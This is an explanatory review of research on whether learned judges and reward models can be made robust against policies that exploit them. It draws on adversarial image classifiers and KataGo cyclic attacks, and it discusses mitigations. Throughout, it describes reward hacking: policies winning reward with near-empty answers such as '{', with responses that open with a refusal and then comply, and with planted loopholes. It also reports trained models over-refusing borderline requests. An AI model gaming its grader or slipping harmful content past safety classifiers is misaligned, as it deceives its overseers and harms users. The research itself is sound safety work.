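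## How patching has fared in image classifiers and Go programs

People who expect patches to fail can point to older work on image classifiers and programs that play the board game Go. In both fields, researchers have repaired known flaws and then attacked the repaired models again.

### Image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. A common test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, or about 3%, which people usually can't notice. An undefended classifier that labels 95% of the original pictures correctly gets every altered one wrong.

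Attackers usually find these alterations by computing the classifier's gradient, which gives the direction of change that increases its error fastest. Some defences made the gradient useless to attackers but left the errors in place. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect, and that new attacks could get around it. Adaptive attacks, which target a particular defence, then became the standard test. But Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen more published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen.

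Most tests of patched judges resemble the weaker tests used on image classifiers and Go programs. Zhao and colleagues tested their repaired judge with a fixed attack of ten chosen strings, all of which it rejected. Li and colleagues trained new policies against their hardened judge, which is closer to an adaptive attack.

Adversarial training has held up better than most other defences. It looks for model parameters θ that minimize the average, over training images x with labels y, of

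max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), over all allowed alterations δ

where L measures the classifier's error. In other words, the classifier trains on the worst alterations that an attack can find, with the correct labels attached. Finding them typically takes ten steps per image, which makes training about nine times as expensive.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended classifiers with a standard set of attacks and lowers a score if someone finds a stronger one. The best results on CIFAR-10 have improved, but more slowly over time:

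| Classifier | Correct on ordinary images | Correct on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.8% | 0% |
| Early adversarial training, 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Best from 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Best from 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| Best from 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Robust accuracy rose by 22 points between the 2018 and 2020 models, but by only 8 between the 2020 and 2024 models. The 2024 result still appears to be the record, as *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found no model on the leaderboard newer than 2024. Four other published defences score below 2% on attacked images. On a harder set with 100 classes, the best classifier on RobustBench correctly classifies 75.2% of ordinary images and 42.7% of attacked ones.

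Making a classifier more robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. The best undefended classifier gets 99.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images right, but comparing it with defended classifiers mixes different model designs. Bunzel also compared 41 defended classifiers with undefended ones of the same design and found that the defended ones were 7.9 percentage points less accurate on average.

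Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the leading 2024 model, described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, on 300 million synthetic images. They then estimated how far larger models and more data could raise the score. Their formula levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance this way would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 modern chips.

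Humans scored only about 90% in a small test because some of the altered pictures no longer looked like their original class, so part of the classifiers' remaining shortfall is due to faulty test pictures. The best classifier is still 16 points below that 90%. Patching made these classifiers much harder to fool, but the improvement slowed long before attacks stopped working.

### Errors that come from useful features

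A flaw is harder to remove if the model's accuracy depends on it. Two experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* suggest that classifiers' accuracy depends partly on the brittle patterns that attackers exploit.

In one experiment, the researchers altered images until a classifier mislabeled them, then trained a new classifier on the altered images with the wrong labels. To a person, the training set would look mislabeled, with pictures of dogs labeled "cat". Yet the new classifier did well on ordinary images, so the alterations must have contained real information about cats. In the other, the researchers removed the brittle patterns from the training images. Classifiers trained on the result were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images.

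Other adversarial examples, like the ones Nakkiran constructed, exploit quirks of one trained model. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs".

Calling a flaw an artifact suggests that developers can remove it without losing accuracy, which is true of the bugs but not of the useful patterns. Judges seem to have both kinds of flaw. When Zhao and colleagues trained a judge to reject near-empty answers, it lost almost no accuracy on ordinary ones, as one would expect if a lone colon carries no information about correctness. But when Fein and colleagues removed a reward model's preference for agreeing with users, the model also made much less use of users' correct suggestions. A better correction might remove the preference while preserving the use of correct suggestions.

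### Superhuman Go programs that lost to weak opponents

Robustness should be easier to achieve in Go. The best programs play far better than people, an opponent can make only legal moves, and the rules determine who won. There is also no trade-off in principle between playing well and being hard to exploit.

KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself and chooses each move by searching possible continuations. It is superhuman with more than 64 "visits" per move, a measure of how much it searches. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained to beat KataGo using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo itself. These opponents won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although amateur players could beat them.

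The researchers found two exploits. One took advantage of KataGo passing too early, and a hard-coded rule against early passing blocked it, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. In the other, the cyclic attack, KataGo builds a ring of connected stones and then lets its opponent surround and capture them. This attack also beat the version with the passing rule. More search helped only a little. The opponent still won 72% of games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move.

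Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already begun the first, which starts a small share of practice games from hand-made positions that contain the cyclic attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an opponent and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design had caused the flaw. They then trained further opponents against each defended program, with these results:

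| Defence | Opponent | Opponent's wins at 512 visits | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic attack | – | 97% | – |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New non-cyclic attack | 91% | – | – |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Updated cyclic attack | – | 65% | 27% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Updated cyclic attack | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Opponent trained through all the rounds | – | 59% | 42% |
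| Nine rounds | Opponent trained from an early version | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | Updated cyclic attack | – | – | 78% |

Every defence failed against at least one new opponent. The hand-made positions had worked against the original attack, which never beat the patched program. But updated attacks won 47% of games at 4,096 visits against the May 2023 version, 65% against the December 2023 version and 75% against the May 2024 version. The attack on the May 2024 version needed only about 290 more GPU-days of training than the attack on the May 2023 version. Another year of patching failed to stop cyclic attacks, though the figures don't show that KataGo became easier to beat, because both the opponents and KataGo's network changed over that year.

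Most of the new attacks were variants of the cyclic one. They differed in features such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it, but an amateur could defend against all of them in almost every game. KataGo had learned to handle its training examples without learning the general idea. At 512 visits, the vision transformer also lost 2.5% of games to the original opponent, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the shared cause is self-play, in which a program faces only opponents that play the way it does.

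The nine rounds gave the program some protection. At 4,096 visits, an opponent trained from an early version won just 4% of games, whereas the original attack had won 97% against the undefended program. The same opponent did well at 512 visits. The hardened program also became weaker at ordinary play, losing 66% of its games to the version from before the nine rounds.

Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against a fixed attack took little computation. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much as training against them. They think training against a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might be enough to fully defend a Go program.

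Later work offers only a partial improvement. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the old network design with transformer layers. On 24 existing games played by the cyclic attacker, the new design reduced their measure of the attack's success from 70% to 24%. Those games are a fixed test, and many image defences passed fixed tests before someone designed a new attack that defeated them.

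### How far the comparison with judges holds

Image attackers in these tests can usually see the classifier's parameters and compute exactly how to increase its error. The Go opponents couldn't do that, but they could query KataGo's network on any position, even while planning their own moves. A policy in ordinary training gets only scores for answers it has already written. It also earns reward for honest work that the judge accepts, while an image attack succeeds only if the classifier fails. A policy is therefore less able to find exploits. This favors the view that exploits are patchable, because a judge may go unexploited through a training run even if a determined attacker could fool it within minutes.

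On the other hand, many classifiers may never face an attacker, while every policy trained against a judge tests it adaptively, because the policy's training changes when the judge does. The Go results are a better precedent for training on hard problems than for training on ones the policy often gets right. The small programs that beat KataGo had almost no chance of winning through good play, so exploits were their main source of reward. A policy is in a similar position on problems it can't solve, and Lyu and colleagues' policies exploited their judges only on hard problems.

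An image attacker can also choose any combination of allowed pixel changes, however unnatural, while a policy can learn only from exploits it happens to write. This difference again favors the view that judge exploits are patchable. It favors that view less when judges are compared with Go programs, because the programs' opponents also had to find their exploits through trial and error.

But image attackers must leave the picture almost unchanged, so its correct label usually stays the same and researchers can train the classifier on the altered picture with that label. A policy can write anything, including a fluent wrong solution that a labeler might accept. This freedom makes its exploits harder to list and label, which favors the view that judges are fundamentally non-robust.

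Developers have an advantage over people who defend classifiers and Go programs, because they control both the judge and the policy trained against it. In most of these experiments the attacker trained against a frozen model. Developers can stop a run, retrain the judge and start again from a policy that has never learned the exploit. The Go results suggest that starting again matters. Against the program hardened over nine rounds, the opponent that had trained through every round won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, while two that started from earlier versions did poorly even at much lower visit counts. The more successful opponent had also trained for much longer, which may explain part of the difference. Developers also need a judge to hold up only until the end of a training run, whereas anyone can keep attacking a published program.

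However, retraining during the search is not enough by itself. Cyclic attacks still worked after the nine rounds of such retraining in Go, where the rules identify the winner without error. Retraining would probably work less well for essays and advice, which have no such rules.

Finally, people can spot some of these failures more easily than others. An amateur can see that KataGo is about to lose its stones, just as anyone can see that "{" is not an answer. Such obvious failures favor the view that judge exploits can be patched. Fluent wrong solutions have no close counterpart in Go, because a program that plays badly eventually loses the game, while a bad essay that convinces both the judge and the reader may never be caught.

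Even an obvious exploit may be hard to train away. Amateurs can use one idea against every cyclic attack, but KataGo still lost to new variants after more than a year of training on examples of such attacks. Liu and colleagues' reference judge also kept rewarding refusals after they added rules against the trick to its prompt. The rule against early passing worked because, like a filter that runs before a judge, it didn't depend on what the neural network had learned.

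## What judge exploits show about specifying values with a learned model

A value specifier is whatever determines which outputs count as good in training. A learned judge is a value specifier whenever its scores are the reward. Some people infer from today's exploits that a learned judge can't specify values for much more capable systems. An exploit such as answering a mathematics problem with "{" does little harm, so the inference depends on further claims. One is that training pushes a system towards whatever the judge scores highly, and that more capable systems push harder. The inference also depends on judges improving too slowly to keep up and on developers fixing only the exploits they can see.

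### When one model optimizes against another

Adam Gleave made most of this argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), which the research organization FAR.AI published. He divides a training scheme into a main system, which will eventually do the work, and helpers, which are models that train or check it. A reward model is a helper, and so is the judge of a debate. If the main system can fool a helper, the scheme inherits the helper's flaws. The risk depends on the main system's ability to find those flaws and on its incentive to exploit them. Gleave rated several schemes on both:

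| Scheme | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Debate and similar forms of oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

These ratings are his own judgments, not measurements. Imitation learning, which trains a model to copy examples, gives the model little incentive to exploit a helper because it doesn't reward high scores from the helper. But it limits the model to roughly the level of the examples. An auditing tool that checks a finished model provides no reward either, but if developers adjust the training and try again whenever a model fails, they select for models that pass.

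When a judge supplies the reward, training necessarily pushes the policy towards high scores. It is less clear that more capable policies exploit the judge more. Huang and colleagues suspected that their policy was too weak to find one of the judge's flaws, but Mahmoud and colleagues saw about as much exploitation from a 7-billion-parameter policy as from a 32-billion-parameter one.

Gleave cites the long record of attacks on image classifiers and the defeats of KataGo as evidence that judges will improve too slowly. He knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. He also gives a counterexample from cryptography. People broke ciphers for centuries, and a standard introduced in 1975 was broken in 1999, but its successor from 2001 is still secure in practice, so a long run of failures doesn't prove that every later design will fail. But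 the comparison may be too favorable to judges, because cryptographers can state exactly what a cipher must do and nobody can do that for a judge of essays.

Some exploits matter more than others. Gleave imagines a reward model for a self-driving car that gives 1 point for arriving, −10 for crashing and, because of misleading stickers on road signs, 3 for circling the block. The flaw wastes the passenger's time but doesn't reward crashing. By his standard, a system is robust enough if nobody can practically exploit it to cause a catastrophe.

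One reader objected that a reward model only has to be right about the current policy's outputs, not withstand every attack, provided that people keep labeling those outputs and developers keep retraining the model. A less robust reward model would then just need more labels. Gleave accepted much of this but thought the number of labels could become enormous. People can keep up if a judge learns to reject a whole family of exploits from a few examples, but if it needs a correction for nearly every exploit, they might as well score the policy's outputs themselves. He was most concerned about developers who want a system to far outperform people. That takes much more training than people can provide labels for, so the developers would rely on the reward model, and the policy would exploit it.

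The reader's objection also depends on people recognizing the exploits they see. They can reasonably be expected to recognize a lone colon as an exploit, but not a fluent wrong proof.

### What remains after training

If training removes only the bad outputs the judge can detect, a growing share of those that remain should be ones it misses. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) measured this for harmful responses. The main judge was Jev, a commercial model that gives the probability that a response is harmful, and the reward on harmful requests was one minus that probability. The researchers counted a harmful response as a confident miss if Jev judged it safe with at least 93% confidence.

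They tracked confident misses both as a share of harmful responses and as a share of all responses to harmful requests. Suppose that before training, 10% of responses are harmful and the judge confidently passes a tenth of those, or 1% of all responses. After training, 2% are harmful and the judge confidently passes three-tenths of those, or 0.6% of all responses. The remaining harmful responses are harder for the judge to detect, but there are fewer of them.

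In all 11 runs with this reward, confident misses became rarer among all responses, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. In the main run, they fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. In most runs, they also became a larger share of the remaining harm, as the pessimistic argument predicts, but they didn't increase to replace the exploits the judge detected.

The result depended on the form of the reward. When Lee and colleagues kept the same judge but gave 1 for any response with less than a 50% probability of harm and 0 otherwise, confident misses rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. A likely reason is that the graded reward is higher for a response with a 5% probability of harm than for one with 40%, while the yes-or-no reward is 1 for both.

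These counts come from another model, Qwen3Guard, and are probably much too high. When human annotators reviewed responses that Qwen3Guard had flagged and Jev had confidently passed, they labeled only 13% as harmful. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict.

### Whether models already know what people value

Before language models, Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that human values are too complex for anyone to write down safely as a goal. In an essay by Yudkowsky, someone whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its center. A machine could grant the wish by throwing her out, because the wish leaves out her survival, her health and nearly everything else the person wants.

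In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that language models had weakened this worry. He distinguished between an AI that understands human values, a function that people can query to learn how good an outcome is, and an AI that cares about maximizing that function. He agreed that MIRI had never doubted that an AI could understand human values. But he thought MIRI had expected the function to be hard to create, and that GPT-4 came close to providing it. GPT-4 usually gave sensible answers to ethical questions and followed the intention behind an instruction instead of its literal wording. Barnett's standard for the function was the judgment of an ordinary person. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or had solved the problem completely.

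Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the hard part was shaping its preferences, and that the complexity of human values makes this harder because there is more to get right. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine might use the bearings, but a lack of good bearings is not what stops people from building one.

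Barnett answered that Yudkowsky was rebutting a claim he hadn't made. Another participant summarized Barnett's point as saying that a short piece of code can now "call GPT and ask it what's good", and Barnett called the summary reasonably accurate. A critic responded that an instruction to phone a random person and ask what's good is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves part of the problem. Others thought the analogy was poor because a person on the phone would be slower than the AI and lack its context, while a language model could be built into the system.

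Judge exploits bear more directly on Barnett's claim than on Yudkowsky's. Barnett describes the goal as a function "that can be optimized safely", but his evidence comes from ordinary questions, so it shows average-case accuracy rather than robustness under optimization. He mentions a second classic difficulty, that the highest-scoring option may be an extreme case where the specification fails, but he argues mainly about complexity. A judge that rewards "{" is a small example of this difficulty. The exploits therefore don't undermine Barnett's point about what models know, but they weaken the inference that this knowledge provides a function a system can safely maximize.

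Judge exploits provide little evidence about whether a system would adopt the values its judge rewards. A policy trained against a flawless judge might still acquire a different aim that produced the same outputs during training. A policy that exploits a judge may not be aiming for high scores, because training makes rewarded answers more common whatever led the policy to write them.

Flawed specifiers can still produce better systems. Gleave notes that InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with a learned reward model, follows instructions much better than the base model and writes less toxic text. Barnett restated his view a year after his original post, emphasizing that language models usually do what their users mean. This is good evidence that learned specifiers can work under the amount of optimization developers had applied by then, but not that they would work under much more.

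### Missing knowledge and unapplied knowledge

A judge can accept a bad answer because it lacks the knowledge to see the error, or because it has the knowledge but doesn't apply it. Barnett's argument concerns what models know, so the second kind of failure is the more important test of it.

Near-empty answers, such as a colon, are the clearest case of a judge failing to use an ability it has. Qwen2.5-72B stopped accepting them on grade-school problems when Zhao and colleagues removed the question from its prompt, so it could evidently distinguish a colon from the reference answer.

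The miscounted pictures are probably another case. A 7-billion-parameter model can presumably add 5, 8 and 28 if it writes out the sum, but Wang's judge had to give its verdict without reasoning. Researchers could check by asking the same judge to add the three numbers.

Other failures look more like missing knowledge. Kenton and colleagues' judge couldn't solve many of the competition problems itself, but its verdicts became more reliable when a critic pointed out errors. This suggests an intermediate case, in which a judge can recognize an error when shown it but can't find it alone.

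Lee and colleagues found another exploit when they replaced Jev with WildGuard, an open safety classifier. In one of two runs, the rate of harmful responses that WildGuard confidently passed rose from 0.95% to 2.01%, according to the reference judge gpt-oss-120b. Most of the responses behind the increase opened with a refusal and then complied with the request. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. If Qwen3Guard would flag the same text without the opening refusal, it can detect the harmful content but fails to do so when a refusal comes first. Deleting the first sentence and grading the response again would test this.

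Sometimes there may be no settled knowledge for a judge to apply, because people disagree about where harm begins. A more knowledgeable judge can't resolve that disagreement. Human reviewers labeled ten of Jev's confident passes harmful, and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of them. But the two annotators didn't both label any of the ten harmful, so these misses may not reflect a weakness that the judges share.

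A judge that lacks knowledge needs better labels or more capability, but one that has the knowledge and doesn't apply it may need a different prompt, time to reason, a narrower question or a critic. General progress in language models will add knowledge, but it won't necessarily make a judge apply that knowledge to outputs that training has selected to mislead it. Better instructions may not be enough either, since they didn't stop Liu and colleagues' reference judge from rewarding refusals, which a model of its size can presumably recognize when asked directly.

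### Whether an aligned system needs a robust judge

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that alignment doesn't require a grader that withstands strong optimization. He imagines a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make the child care about her evaluation of how hard he works, or about working hard itself.

A child who cares about his evaluator's rating will look for whatever plan she would rate highest, including plans that deceive her, so her evaluation has to be right about every plan he can think of. A child who cares about working hard has no reason to deceive her, and his idea of hard work can be a little off without causing disaster. If he can reflect on his own thinking, he will also avoid fooling himself, since that would lead to less work. Turner concludes that the need for an unbeatable grader comes from building systems that aim for high evaluations.

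One critic asked how the mother is supposed to give her child the right value. Suppose developers want a system to value diamonds but mistakenly reward it for producing pictures of diamonds. It may come to value and pursue the pictures themselves, even though it has no grader to fool. The critic added that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the system can't exploit its errors. A defender of Turner replied that every design risks instilling the wrong value, but a system that aims at evaluations also has the problem of deception.

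Turner's argument implies that developers who use a language-model judge to instill values need it to be right only about the outputs it actually rewards during training, not about every possible output. Gleave's reader proposed almost the same standard. The judges in the experiments often failed even this standard, because they rewarded bad answers that policies actually wrote. Turner's view suggests that a few mistaken rewards might do no lasting harm to what a system values. The experiments don't show whether this is true, because they measured the policies' outputs and not their values.

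### Limiting the pressure on a judge

Even if no judge withstands unlimited optimization, one that withstands a limited amount might be enough for developers. Gleave regards robustness as largely intractable and is most interested in methods that don't depend on it.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a loophole planted in the prompt. The model's true reward, measured on problems without the loophole, peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the training data and to zero after two. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the collapse. But finding the peak requires a measure of quality that the exploit doesn't affect, and for essays or advice that may mean another judge.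 Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule needs no such measure during training, but it gives up part of the possible reward.

Another option is to restrict how far the policy moves from its starting model. A small KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse in Deng and colleagues' run, and a stronger one would also restrict useful learning. Gleave adds that staying close to the starting model preserves its flaws.

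Deng and colleagues instead restricted the direction of movement. They first trained briefly on clean examples and recorded how each of the model's weight matrices changed. A standard decomposition of that change gives the K directions that account for most of it. If the columns of U are those directions and Λ contains their relative sizes, each later gradient G becomes:

G′ = U Λ Uᵀ G

This removes any part of the update that points outside the chosen directions. The idea came from comparing two training runs. In the run without exploitation, the main direction of change at step 20 had an average similarity of about 0.8 to that at step 80, where 1 means identical. In the run with exploitation, the average was about 0.2 lower.

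| Method | Peak true reward | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.390 | 0.000 |
| Restricted to 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Restricted to 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Restricted to 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The restriction delayed exploitation but may not prevent it. Under ordinary training, the policy exploited the loophole almost fully within about 50 steps. With 5 or 10 directions, it began to exploit the loophole only after about 200 steps, and with one direction it did not do so in the full 400 steps. Judging by the batch size, two passes take about 190 steps, so the table probably ends just before the policies with 5 and 10 directions began to exploit the loophole.

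This result is preliminary and comes from one small model, and the exploit was a planted loophole, not a flaw in a learned judge. The method also needs clean examples, which are harder to get for open-ended tasks. It might work less well against fluent wrong solutions. Writing one probably uses many of the same skills as writing a correct solution, so the updates from the two may point in similar directions.

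Developers can also mix rewards, so that a policy gains less by exploiting any one of them. When Lee and colleagues rewarded Llama-3.1-8B only for avoiding harm and needless refusals, its answers became less useful, winning only 23% and 34% of comparisons with the original model's answers in two runs. Adding a helpfulness score on harmless requests raised these win rates to 59% and 53%. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 28.7% to between 1.7% and 3.3%.

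The mixture worked less well for Qwen2.5-7B, which still lost to the original model in more than half of comparisons. In one run it refused 70% of borderline requests, compared with 18% before training. The helpfulness score also came from Jev, so the mixture added another criterion but not an independent judge.

Adding rules, as Qwen3's developers did, reduces reliance on learned judges, but tasks that no rule can check still depend on those judges. Rules also offer little protection if a learned judge can overrule them, as in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

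Finally, developers can test a judge before relying on it. Lee and colleagues first tested Jev on human-labeled responses, where it confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Such tests are cheap, and regrading all 4,324 test items when a new version of Jev came out cost 14 cents. Reducing the errors costs more. Raising the required confidence from 93% to 99% cut confident misses from 11.2% of harmful responses to 1.9%, but it would increase the share of all responses sent to a stronger judge from 19% to 63%.

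Tests on fixed responses could not have predicted the difference between the graded and yes-or-no rewards, because both came from the same judge. An ordinary safety benchmark wouldn't have revealed the problem either, since the yes-or-no reward also lowered the success rate of harmful requests, to about 16%. Only a training run showed that confident misses were increasing. A serious check therefore has to include trial training, ideally with two reference judges and some human review. The judge's fees were only about $2 for a run with the graded reward, but that excludes the cost of training the policy and paying annotators.

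Gleave suggests using such trial runs to repair the judge as well. Developers would train the policy for a while, have people label its latest outputs, and retrain the judge on those labels. They would then return the policy to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the training with the corrected judge, moving on only when people approved of the result. The policy they kept would have received little or no reward for the exploits that people found. Gleave proposes measuring how much extra training the judge's weak robustness makes necessary. The method works only for exploits that people recognize.
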